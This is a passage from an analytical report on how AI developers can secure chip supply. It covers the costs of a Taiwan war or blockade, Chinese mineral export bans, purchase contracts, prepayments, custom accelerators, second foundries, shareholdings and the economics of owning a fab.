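The global war figure equals about $10.6 trillion. The model adds up damage from chip shortages, lost trade and financial uncertainty. It assumes that output in each industry that uses chips falls in line with the chip supply. A blockade cuts production of advanced electronics by 60 per cent and of cars and home electronics by 30 per cent. In a war, the cuts outside China are 75 and 65 per cent. For trade, the model treats sanctions as tariffs and estimates which goods could no longer pass through ports near the fighting. If an industry suffers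 both a chip shortage and lost trade, the model counts only the larger loss. For financial markets, it adds a jump in uncertainty, which in the war scenario is about as large as the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

The results depend heavily on what the model assumes about chips. Companies with large stockpiles of chips would do better than the model implies, and those that can use only Taiwanese chips would do worse. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15 per cent of world GDP. The model also assumes that the war and the blockade would each last a full year, though Bloomberg Economics expects either would probably end sooner.

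In 2023, the Institute for Economics and Peace estimated that a blockade would reduce world output by $2.7 trillion, or 2.8 per cent, within a year, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported. That is about half of Bloomberg's later figure for the same event, so these estimates give only a rough idea of the scale of the loss.

Bloomberg's estimate of the cost of a war over Taiwan has hardly changed from the earlier $10 trillion figure reported in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. The financial exposure has grown much faster. TSMC's top 20 customers were worth $7.4 trillion then, and its top ten alone are now worth $14 trillion. Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that a crisis could cause a larger financial shock than its model implies, because so much of the stock market's value depends on optimism about AI.

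### How likely an interruption is

Most experts consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in the near future. Kavanagh (2025), in *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?*, surveyed American specialists in security and China for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint. She contacted 162 people in early 2025, and 51 replied. About 85 per cent of respondents rated an invasion within five years as unlikely or very unlikely, and none rated it very likely.

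In December 2025, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026, *Surveying the Experts*) asked 79 former US officials and China experts whether the risk of a US-China war over Taiwan in the next three years was higher or lower than a year earlier. Forty-one per cent thought it was higher and 24 per cent thought it was lower. The two surveys are compatible, since an expert can believe that a war is unlikely but becoming more likely. Neither survey gives a numerical probability.

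A Chinese blockade of Taiwan is more likely than an invasion, according to American and Taiwanese experts surveyed by Lin and colleagues and a review of published forecasts by the Swedish Institute of International Affairs. Bloomberg Economics still considers a full blockade unlikely, because it could escalate into war without giving China control of Taiwan. It considers a further rise in tension the most likely outcome over the next five years.

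Some analysts think that the danger of a Chinese attack on Taiwan is overstated. Kavanagh argues that US military commanders have an incentive to exaggerate it to win funding from Congress. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, argues that China's leader, Xi Jinping, will probably not attack in the coming years unless Taiwan declares independence or crosses another of China's red lines. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the analyst Amanda Hsiao, who said in March that China's purges of senior officers had ruled out an invasion for at least two years. But only 13 per cent of the experts whom Lin and colleagues surveyed in December thought the purges would prevent China from using significant force in that period.

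Dependence on chips might discourage a war, a possibility that Pham and Scholten (2026) examine in *The Chain of Peace*. China would lose 11 per cent of its GDP in Bloomberg's war scenario, partly because its factories also need Taiwanese chips. But the Council on Foreign Relations article argues that China's interest in unification does not depend on economic benefit. It adds that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using foreign foundries for advanced chips. If Chinese companies no longer need TSMC, this deterrent will weaken.

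The main reply to the sceptics is that even a small chance matters when the loss would be so large, and Kavanagh accepts this principle. Expert opinion can also change quickly. After President Trump met Xi in May 2026, an unnamed Trump adviser saw a "much higher likelihood" of a move on Taiwan within five years and warned that the US chip supply chain would not be ready (Kapper, 2026, *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?*). However, one adviser's opinion is weaker evidence than the surveys.

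A fab begun now would not reach full production before late 2029, and would produce little or nothing during the three years that Lin and colleagues asked about, which end in December 2028. It could protect a developer only against a later crisis, and these surveys provide almost no evidence about that.

### Denial

The most extensive denial of supply so far is the US refusal to let China buy advanced accelerators and the machines to make them. China has responded by restricting materials, which matters more to a fab owner in the United States.

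China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and in 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply. China suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). The suspension also covers antimony and very hard materials. A separate ban on sales to US military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

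Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets and many other products. China mines about 69 per cent of the world's supply and processes 92 per cent. Since April 2025, it has required exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including yttrium, which toolmakers use to protect the inside of etching machines. In October 2025, China added five more metals and extended its rules to foreign companies. They would have needed a Chinese licence to export any product with even a trace of Chinese rare earths, even from one foreign country to another.

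China suspended the October rules after a trade agreement with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The rules could return on 10 January. China never suspended the April licences, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

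A denial of supply can end in a day if two governments reach an agreement, but a buyer that needs another source may wait years for one. Gallium should be among the easier materials to source elsewhere. It is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and refineries outside China could extract it with extra equipment. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing aluminium ore and zinc processing could supply five times as much gallium as the world now produces. But Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, and a new producer would face the same risk. In a survey by Lin and colleagues, 52 per cent of experts thought China could use its position in rare earths for up to five more years, and another 30 per cent thought it could do so for more than ten.

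The first companies to suffer are those that the ban names and those with little stock. US military suppliers remain under the strictest rules.

### Whether the danger is a higher price or a lost input

Akimitsu argues that the main threat to AI from an input with concentrated supply is losing it, since a higher price would hardly matter. A small price rise adds to a product's cost only in proportion to θ, the input's share of that cost, and θ is close to zero for gallium.

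For larger price changes, if the price is multiplied by *r* and the manufacturer cannot use less of the input, the product's cost rises by θ(*r* − 1). The table shows the result for four inputs. The gallium share is only an illustration, and the HBM and logic shares are Epoch AI's estimates for spending on accelerator components in 2025.

| Input | Share of cost | Added cost if the price doubles | Added cost if the price triples |
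|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium in a chip | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Logic dies in an accelerator | 14% | 14% | 28% |
| DRAM in a phone or laptop | up to 30% | up to 30% | up to 60% |
| HBM in an accelerator | 67% | 67% | 134% |

In the present shortage, DRAM prices have risen to two or three times their earlier level, according to the research firm IDC. In response, Dell planned to raise PC prices by 15 to 20 per cent, and Apple raised prices for new products in June. HBM makes up a larger share of an accelerator's cost than ordinary DRAM does of a PC's. If HBM prices triple in 2027, as Bernstein expects for HBM4, an accelerator's total component cost could more than double.

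Akimitsu's formula predicts all of this, but the paper's general conclusion that the threat is "the loss of the input itself rather than a higher price" holds for minerals but not for memory. In a memory shortage, price and loss are hard to separate, because a high price is one way poorer buyers lose their supply. The largest AI companies pay more and receive their chips, while a university may have to give up its purchase.

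An input that makes up a tiny share of the total cost is cheap to stockpile, so a company can protect itself against a gallium ban at little expense while the ban is suspended. A year's supply of HBM, however, would tie up an enormous amount of money. Price rises are a weak reason to own a logic fab. If TSMC doubled its prices, the component bill would rise by only 14 per cent, and a new owner's wafers might well cost more than TSMC's. The stronger reason is to get logic dies when TSMC has none to sell.

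### What an owned fab would still depend on

An owner can decide which dies its fab makes, but it still has to buy almost everything the fab uses. Five companies supply 70 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and five supply 90 per cent of blank silicon wafers. Installed machines can keep running if their maker stops selling new ones, but without spare parts and specialist maintenance, output would gradually fall. Chemicals and gases would run out much sooner, because the fab consumes them every day.

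**In a shortage,** the fab would run and its owner would no longer compete for TSMC's logic wafers. But to equip the fab, the owner would first have to wait for the same machines that TSMC is ordering, and the fab's chips would still need HBM and packaging, which are also scarce. If Samsung has sold most of its output through 2029, the owner of a fab that opens around then will find little uncommitted memory at Samsung unless it has already signed a contract.

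If chip supply were interrupted, how much an owned fab would help would depend on how far the disruption spread. If China blockaded Taiwan but ships could still reach South Korea and Japan, a fab in the United States could probably get most of its materials, and high-bandwidth memory would still arrive. TSMC does most of its packaging in Taiwan, so the owner would also need packaging elsewhere to finish accelerators. An owned fab would be most valuable in this situation, since few competitors could obtain new accelerators.

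A wider war would be much harder to withstand. Bloomberg's scenario includes damage to shipping through South Korean and Japanese ports. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM in South Korea, and Micron makes less than 2 per cent of its memory in the United States. Micron's planned US plants should raise that share to 10 per cent over the next decade. Until then, an American fab might still make compute dies but have no memory to package with them.

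A fire or power failure could also disrupt a developer's own fab. TSMC can move some work to other sites after such an event, while a developer with one plant could lose all of its production.

**In a denial,** owning a fab can increase a company's exposure. A company that buys finished chips leaves TSMC to buy the materials, but a fab owner has to obtain them itself. China's suspended ban on exporting gallium and germanium to the United States would, if reinstated, cover a fab in Texas but not one in Taiwan. The owner would also need export licences from other governments for foreign machines and parts. It could stockpile metals and common spare parts, but many chemicals have a limited shelf life, and spare parts can't replace ASML's engineers for long.

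## Securing supply without owning a plant

A developer worried about chip supply has several options short of building a fab. In rough order of increasing commitment, it can sign long-term purchase contracts, pay in advance, design its own chip, prepare a second foundry, pay for a supplier's new capacity, or link itself to a supplier through shares.

Most developers rent accelerators from a cloud company or buy them from Nvidia, so their supply is only as secure as Nvidia's contracts with manufacturers.

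### Long-term purchase contracts

In a long-term contract, the supplier reserves a quantity for the buyer, often for several years. Many of these contracts are "take-or-pay", so the buyer pays for the agreed quantity even if it no longer wants it. The supplier can then expand with less fear of an idle fab, and the buyer gets priority over customers without contracts when capacity is short.

Nvidia uses these contracts more than any other company in the industry. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive. Memory accounted for up to $160 billion, including an agreement with SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. By November the total had reached $390 billion, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*.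 In the quarter to October, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, so the products it sold cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of supply, though growth and higher memory prices will shorten that period.

Even this does not meet demand. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, its finance chief, Colette Kress, called the commitments "essential". She said customers' forecasts would let the company double its sales in the next fiscal year, but supply would limit growth to about 70 per cent. Nvidia thus expects to deliver about 85 per cent of what its customers want. It expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, when that fiscal year ends.

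The contracts have not protected Nvidia from higher prices either. Kress said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in 2027. She forecast that gross margin would fall to between 71 and 72 per cent before Nvidia's own price increases took effect.

How much a buyer should commit to depends on its profit margin. Suppose it loses a profit *m* on each unit it could have sold but did not have, and loses *c* on each unit it bought but did not need. One more unit under contract earns *m* if demand turns out higher than the contracted quantity *Q*, and costs *c* if it does not. The buyer should add units until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when

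*F*(*Q*) = *m* / (*m* + *c*)

where *F*(*Q*) is the probability that demand will be no higher than *Q*. Nvidia makes about 75 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales and spends the other 25 on making the product, so the ratio is 0.75. It should contract for so much that demand has only a one-in-four chance of exceeding it. A PC maker with a gross margin of 20 per cent should contract for so little that demand has a four-in-five chance of exceeding it. The formula treats unneeded units as worthless, which is too pessimistic for memory, but it helps to explain why accelerator designers can outbid everyone else for long contracts.

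Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's advance buying in effect denies its competitors enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers.

AI developers sign similar contracts with companies that sell or rent out chips, rather than with the fabs themselves. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments cover about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, and Amazon's cloud business is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, according to Nvidia. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic为什么都开始自己造芯片？* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic has a chip supply arrangement with Google worth about $36 billion and will pay the data-centre company Nscale about $45 billion over six years to rent Nvidia hardware in West Virginia.

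Announced supply deals are not always binding. In October 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI's data-centre programme with memory from up to 900,000 wafers a month. That would be more than enough for the gigawatt a week Altman has spoken of, but a letter of intent normally obliges neither side to trade.

If demand falls, a binding contract can leave the buyer paying for chips it doesn't need. AMD's agreement with GlobalFoundries obliged it to buy about $500 million worth of wafers in the last quarter of 2012. PC sales were weak, so AMD took only $115 million worth and agreed to pay $320 million to get out of buying the rest. Nvidia had a similar but milder problem in its 2023 fiscal year, when sales of gaming chips dropped and it wrote off about $2.2 billion in inventory and purchase obligations.

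Supply contracts help mainly in a shortage. They usually excuse a supplier from delivering if an earthquake, war or blockade prevents it, and they do not protect a buyer from government restrictions. When the United States began requiring licences in April 2025 to export the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for China, Nvidia still owed its suppliers for parts and took a charge of $4.5 billion.

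### Paying in advance

A prepayment is a stronger commitment than a promise to buy, because the supplier has the money before it delivers anything. Memory makers are wary of overbuilding, so they are more willing to add capacity for a customer that has already paid than for one that has only given them a forecast. In 2005, Apple needed flash memory for its iPod music players and agreed to prepay five manufacturers, including Samsung, Hynix and Micron, a total of $1.25 billion for supply through 2010.

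The direct cost of paying in advance is the return the money could have earned elsewhere. A buyer that pays $10 billion two years before delivery, when it could have earned 10 per cent a year on that money, gives up $2.1 billion. It also takes on a risk that ordinary customers avoid, because if the supplier goes bankrupt before delivering, the buyer may have to seek repayment alongside the other creditors.

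The timing of a prepayment also matters. The money can persuade a supplier to expand, but it cannot buy wafers from a fab that has already sold all its output, as Google found when it made a late request to TSMC.

Many AI developers do not have the cash to secure supply on their own. The leading labs are growing "faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support", Kress said on the August call. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in them and is using its own credit to help one unnamed lab obtain nearly 2 gigawatts of hardware. The lab gets its accelerators sooner, but it becomes more closely tied to Nvidia because the support is for Nvidia hardware.

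### From Altman's fabs to OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI considered a plan for chip plants before it settled for designing chips. In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that Altman had been seeking billions of dollars in the Middle East for a chip venture to compete with Nvidia. By January 2024, according to Bloomberg, the plan had grown into a worldwide network of fabs, and Altman had discussed it with the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the whole project, including power supply, might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion.

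In the plan the Journal described, investors would pay for the fabs, established chipmakers such as TSMC would build and operate them, and OpenAI would promise to be a large customer. This was closer to a huge purchase contract with outside finance than to vertical integration. The upper figure was more than a hundred times what TSMC is spending on expansion and equipment in 2026.

In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had put the fab plan aside because of the cost and time required. A small team under Richard Ho, who had worked on Google's TPUs, was designing a chip with Broadcom instead, and OpenAI had secured manufacturing capacity at TSMC for 2026. A year later, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators.

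They presented the first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. It is built for inference, which means running a model after training. OpenAI's engineers defined the chip, Broadcom helped design it and TSMC made it, all in less than 18 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. The design took nine months because the companies automated some of the work with AI, SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reported. Deployment is due to begin at the end of 2026.

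By C.C. Wei's estimates, fabs begun in early 2024 would have reached full production between 2027 and 2029. Designing a chip was faster and far cheaper, but it added no manufacturing capacity, and TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than it is now. The fab plan may have been impossible to finance, but its premise that the world would build too few fabs looks more plausible in late 2026 than it did when OpenAI dropped the plan.

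### What a custom chip secures

Google and Amazon took this route long before OpenAI. Google began using TPUs in its data centres in 2015, and Broadcom has helped design most generations. Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs the same year and later introduced two families of accelerators, Inferentia for inference and Trainium mainly for training. TSMC makes both companies' accelerators.

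Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. In August 2026 it confirmed that it would design a chip alongside its future models, so that the chip's memory and other specifications match what the models need. SiliconANGLE expects the chip to be for inference, while Reuters reported that Anthropic was also considering training chips. According to the same Reuters report, relayed by 凤凰网, Anthropic considered buying the chip start-up MatX for about $7 billion to speed up the work. It decided against the purchase, and the two companies are now discussing ways to cooperate.

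A developer that designs its own chips gains mainly a lower price. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75 per cent, customers pay four dollars for every dollar that Nvidia spends on making the product. A developer with its own design pays closer to cost, plus a fee or margin for a partner such as Broadcom. If the partner's margin brought the total to two dollars, the developer would halve its bill. *Design Conductor 2.0* puts the cost of developing a chip at $400 million, which is about 1 per cent of the $40 billion or so that Nvidia gives as its potential revenue from one gigawatt of its newest hardware.

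The developer also no longer depends on Nvidia's decisions about whom to supply first. It gains bargaining power even if it makes few chips, because it can credibly threaten to buy less from Nvidia.

A developer that designs its own chip still depends on the manufacturers. Jalapeño uses TSMC's wafers and advanced packaging, and the large models it runs need fast memory just as they do on Nvidia's hardware. Suppose TSMC can start 100 AI wafers, 70 for Nvidia and 30 for everyone else. If a developer replaces Nvidia accelerators with its own, some of Nvidia's wafers may go to the developer instead, but there are still only 100. Anthropic uses accelerators from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but TSMC makes the leading chips of all three.

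A custom design could ease the shortage if it did more work with each wafer. According to OpenAI's August results, Jalapeño processed more per unit of power at its peak than the commercial systems it was compared with, including Nvidia's Blackwell, on a public inference benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. But a chip can save power while using more silicon. UBS estimates that a gigawatt of Google's TPU v7p takes about 40 per cent more logic wafers than a gigawatt of Blackwell Ultra, which suggests that this may be common. A developer short of wafers should compare designs by the work they do per wafer and per stack of HBM.

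A custom chip can also arrive too late. Jalapeño beat Blackwell in August, but Nvidia was already shipping Rubin, the next generation, before Jalapeño's deployment began. A chip designed for current models may also be a poor fit for later ones, and the developer bears that loss alone. This is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic keep signing large contracts for Nvidia hardware. On the August call, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the labs would keep using Nvidia hardware because the same system can run any model, for training or inference, in any cloud. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the labs' purchases so far are consistent with his claim.

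### A second foundry

A developer that owns its chip design can choose the manufacturer, an option Nvidia's customers lack. In September 2026, Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI Korea, said the company was working with Samsung on "joint production and research" for its next-generation chips. OpenAI did not explain whether Samsung would make Jalapeño or a different processor, according to Tom's Hardware. Samsung is also reported to be the manufacturer of Anthropic's chip (Martindale, 2026, *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*), but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

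Samsung is an attractive second source because it runs a leading-edge foundry, makes HBM and offers advanced packaging. Its logic fabs are in South Korea and the United States, so a blockade of Taiwan would not stop them directly. It also has a much smaller share of the foundry market than TSMC, so it has more reason to seek a new customer.

Moving a design there takes far more than sending Samsung the same file. The developer can keep the architecture and most of the code that describes the circuits. It then has to do the following again:

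1. Obtain Samsung's design rules and libraries of basic circuits, and license or develop the blocks that connect the chip to its memory and to other chips. These blocks depend on the process, and if one does not exist for it, the project waits.
2. Lay out the whole chip anew. Transistors and wires have different sizes and speeds on each process, so the parts no longer fit or run in time with one another as they did.
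3. Verify the layout and pay for a new set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A set for a leading-edge chip costs tens of millions of dollars.
4. Make and test the first samples, which takes 20 to 26 weeks in the fab and packaging plant. If they contain a serious fault, the developer corrects the masks and repeats much of this step.
5. Redesign the package for Samsung's method of joining logic and HBM, and qualify the finished accelerator in servers.

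If a full design takes 18 to 36 months, a transfer might take one to two years. AI tools may sharply reduce the design work, as they apparently did for Jalapeño, but not the time in the fab. If a transfer costs half as much as a new design, the bill would be about $200 million, or 0.5 per cent of the $40 billion Nvidia could charge for a gigawatt. For a large developer, time and a shortage of engineers are bigger obstacles than money.

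Companies that design phone chips have successfully used two manufacturers at once and switched between them. Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9 processor for its 2015 iPhones. The two versions ran the same software, but Samsung's measured 96 mm² and TSMC's about 104 mm². Qualcomm moved its leading phone chip from Samsung to TSMC in 2022 and announced the new version less than six months after the old one, though it must have started the work earlier. It reported up to 30 per cent better power efficiency, so a developer moving in the other direction might lose efficiency.

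The other danger is low yield. If Samsung's process has more defects than TSMC's, a developer that pays per wafer has to buy more wafers to get the same number of working chips. It may also lose standing at TSMC because it orders less there.

A second foundry protects against an interruption in Taiwan only if the developer is already making chips at that foundry. If it has only prepared a design, it will ask for capacity in the same week as every other TSMC customer. The developer therefore has to order regularly from Samsung in normal years and pay more per chip for part of its supply. A second foundry does not solve the HBM problem, since both versions of the chip need HBM.

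### Paying for a supplier's new capacity

When suppliers have no spare capacity, a customer can help them expand. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced a multiyear agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the bases on which packagers mount finished chips. Kinsus will expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than three and a half times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have the added capacity in place in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia made a similar agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and is working with Amkor and SPIL to expand packaging. In its announcement, Nvidia did not disclose how the costs will be divided, so it may be paying for buildings and machines or only promising to buy the output.

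Only new capacity relieves a shortage without taking chips from another buyer. Building it is slow, however, even for substrates, which are much easier to make than logic chips. The Kinsus expansion also leaves Nvidia as exposed to a blockade of Taiwan as before, because it is in Taoyuan, near Taipei.

The best-known precedent is from 2012, when ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, invited its biggest customers to help fund the development of EUV scanners and tools for larger, 450 mm wafers. Intel, TSMC and Samsung together promised €1.38 billion for research over five years and bought 23 per cent of ASML's shares for about €3.85 billion. Intel contributed the most, with €829 million for research and a 15 per cent stake.

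The investors got no exclusive rights. Their shares carried no votes except in unusual circumstances, and ASML stated that every chipmaker would be able to buy the resulting machines. The industry later abandoned 450 mm wafers, but EUV succeeded. Samsung and TSMC were using it in volume production by 2019. Intel, which had paid for the largest share of the programme, did not do so until 2023 because it was slow to adapt its own process to the machines. Without the investment, all three companies might have waited longer for EUV.

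Apple's attempt to fund a sapphire supplier ended much worse. In 2013 it agreed to lend GT Advanced Technologies $578 million as prepayments, so that GT could fill a plant in Arizona with furnaces and grow sapphire for screens. Apple owned the building and did not have to buy the sapphire. GT had mostly sold furnaces until then and could not make large crystals reliably enough. Apple withheld the last instalment of $139 million, and GT filed for bankruptcy in October 2014. Apple had secured a building, machines and a claim to all the output, but GT lacked the manufacturing skill and could not acquire it in a year, even with Apple's money.

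An AI developer that wants to pay for capacity should prefer a supplier that already makes the product well and lacks only space or machines. TSMC, SK Hynix and Micron fit that description. They are also the suppliers that least need a customer's money, so the developer may have to offer a long purchase commitment instead.

### Shareholdings

In November 2026, TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI (Chen, *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026). This reversed the ASML case, in which customers bought shares in a supplier. TSMC then bought about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic for roughly $500 million, at the price of Anthropic's public share offering (webindia123, *TSMC invests USD 500 million in Anthropic*, 2026). That implies a value of around $1.7 trillion for the whole company.

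Anthropic invited seven technology companies to buy shares privately alongside the offering, and TSMC invested the least. The others were Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom and Micron (Newtalk, *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI 同步成立投資子公司*, 2026). Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said the investments would strengthen the AI ecosystem that TSMC is part of.

The stake gives TSMC almost no financial reason to favour Anthropic. If extra wafers raised Anthropic's value by $10 billion, TSMC's share of the gain would be $3 million. TSMC also plans to own part of OpenAI, so it would gain nothing by moving wafers from one to the other. Closer contact with the labs may still help them indirectly, by giving TSMC a better view of future demand before it decides how many fabs to build. On the day it approved the investments, the board also approved $40.9 billion for new capacity and research (Parekh,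 2026, *TSMC, the Other AI Central Bank, Steps In*), which will do far more for the labs' supply than the investments will.

Larger shareholdings have not guaranteed wafers either. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators and AMD's share price rises. The arrangement works like a large discount and gives AMD a strong reason to serve OpenAI well, but AMD still has to get its wafers from TSMC. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of shares in Intel, which owns fabs. That agreement covered products the two companies would develop together and did not commit Intel to making Nvidia's accelerators.

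A developer would need a controlling stake to decide what a foundry makes, and it would then own a plant. Other chip designers would hesitate to send their layouts to a fab that a competitor controls, or to rely on that competitor for their place in the queue, which is a problem TSMC does not have. Some would leave, and the developer would have to fill the empty capacity with its own chips.

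## Whether owning a plant pays

A developer that buys control of a foundry or builds its own fab pays the plant's costs instead of a supplier's price. Economists have several explanations for why a company might want this even when an outside supplier is cheaper. Most start from the weaknesses of contracts.

### The case for ownership

Before a designer chooses a foundry, several may compete for its order. Once the designer has laid out its chip for TSMC's process, moving to Samsung might cost $200 million and take one to two years. TSMC could then raise its price by almost as much as the move would cost the designer. If the delay would cost $5 billion in lost profit, the increase could approach about $5.2 billion. Economists call this hold-up, and Oliver Williamson made it central to the theory of the firm in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

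Hold-up can also hurt the supplier. If a foundry built a fab for a single developer, the developer could demand a lower price once the foundry had paid for the fab. A foundry that expects this will build too little capacity. If one company owns both the design and the fab, neither side can exploit the other.

TSMC has a reason to restrain its prices, because designers choose a foundry again for each new generation of chips. Even so, its gross margin rose from 56.1 per cent in 2024 to 59.9 per cent in 2025 (TSMC, 2026), and to 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC attributed the latest rise to cost savings and fuller fabs on its earnings call (Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). Its customers' lack of alternatives probably helped too.

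Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed the argument further in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). No contract can settle every decision in a fab, such as whose wafers go first when a machine fails or when to convert a line to a newer process. Whoever owns the plant decides whatever the contract leaves open. But the other side then has less reason to put in effort, because the owner can keep most of the benefit. Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the side whose effort matters more.

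SpaceX and Tesla have disagreed with TSMC over this kind of control at Terafab. In October 2026, Elon Musk said that his companies would build and run the plant and that TSMC could at most rent part of it, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克拟与台积电重谈Terafab合作 晶圆厂运营权成谈判焦点* (2026). C.C. Wei replied on TSMC's earnings call that various forms of cooperation were possible, but that TSMC had to operate the fab. By Grossman and Hart's reasoning, TSMC has the stronger claim to control because yield depends on its engineers' know-how. A developer's claim would be stronger if most of the gain came from adapting the process to its own chips.

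Another reason to integrate is that separate firms each add their own profit margin. Akimitsu recounts a 1950 result by the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed that a chain of monopolies charges more and produces less than a single integrated firm. Suppose a chip costs $20 to make, and customers buy 100 − *P* chips at a price of *P* dollars. An integrated monopolist would charge $60, sell 40 chips and earn $1,600. If the foundry and the designer are separate monopolists, the foundry charges the designer $60 and the designer charges customers $80. They sell 20 chips and earn $1,200 between them. Customers and both companies would be better off if the two merged.

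TSMC and Nvidia both earn large margins on AI accelerators. TSMC's latest gross margin is 66.4 per cent, which means it charges Nvidia about three dollars for every dollar of manufacturing cost. Nvidia, with a margin of about 75 per cent, then charges its customers about twelve dollars.

A custom chip already avoids most of Nvidia's margin, so owning a fab would remove only TSMC's. Logic dies account for about 14 per cent of spending on accelerator components, so an owner that matched TSMC's costs would save about 9 per cent of the component bill. In a shortage, Spengler's gain in output also disappears, because capacity limits how many chips the foundry can sell, whatever it charges. An owner adds to output by building capacity that would not otherwise exist.

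A supplier can also refuse to sell. Akimitsu cites work by Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole on foreclosure, in which a company uses its control of a bottleneck to keep an input from its rivals. For example, Google supplies TPUs to Anthropic and competes with it in AI models, so it might one day prefer to keep the chips for itself. TSMC has much less reason to do this, because it sells neither models nor chips of its own. The more immediate danger at TSMC is that a richer customer such as Nvidia reserves the capacity first. Owning a fab would protect a developer's supply of logic dies from both risks, but another company could still withhold the memory it needs.

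### The case for the foundry

In 2025, TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers. When one customer needs fewer wafers than it expected, another often needs more, so their forecast errors partly cancel. Suppose there are 25 customers of equal size, and each one's demand typically differs from its forecast by 30 per cent. If their errors are independent, total demand typically differs from its forecast by only 30/√25, or 6 per cent.

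This advantage has shrunk as AI has grown. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, made up 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张. A collapse in AI spending would hit most of those customers at once. If the correlation between customers' forecast errors is 0.5, total demand differs from its forecast by about 22 per cent. Phone makers, who bring in another 21 per cent of revenue, could take up some of the idle capacity.

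The largest developers can also now fill a fab on their own. One module would take 1 to 2.5 years to supply the logic for OpenAI's planned 10 gigawatts of custom chips, so a developer with plans on that scale could keep a module busy for as long as those plans hold.

Pooling also spreads the cost of research. TSMC spent 6.5 per cent of its 2025 revenue on research, or about $7.9 billion, which comes to about $530 for each of its 15 million wafers. A company that spent the same amount to support a single module would pay $33,000 per wafer. Licensing a process could avoid most of this expense, though the owner of the process would charge a fee.

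A foundry with many products can also start a new process on small chips. At an early density of 0.4 defects per square centimetre, 67 per cent of one-square-centimetre dies would have no defects, compared with 4 per cent of dies the size of a large accelerator. Sales of phone chips can therefore pay for wafers while engineers reduce defects. A developer that makes only large accelerators would have little to sell during that period, even if it switched off the faulty parts of each die.

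TSMC's fab in Arizona had a similar advantage. In October 2024, its head said that early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) points out that TSMC had already run the process in Taiwan for more than two years, and that most of the early chips in Arizona measured only about 100 mm². A company building its first fab would have no older plant to copy.

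A foundry can keep using a plant after the newest chips move to a more advanced process. The 5 and 7 nanometre processes still accounted for 38 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC is also converting some 5-nanometre machines to make 3-nanometre wafers, and it can shift work among its 7, 5 and 3 nanometre lines. It is still developing its 0.18-micrometre process, which dates from the late 1990s. A developer that always wants the newest accelerators would have to refit its fab every few years or find other chips to make there.

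### The cost of a wafer

Tom's Hardware puts the cost of a 2-nanometre fab module at $25 billion to $35 billion. For a plant that costs *K*, lasts *L* years and can process *W* wafers a year, the depreciation on each wafer is

*K* / (*L* × *W* × *u*)

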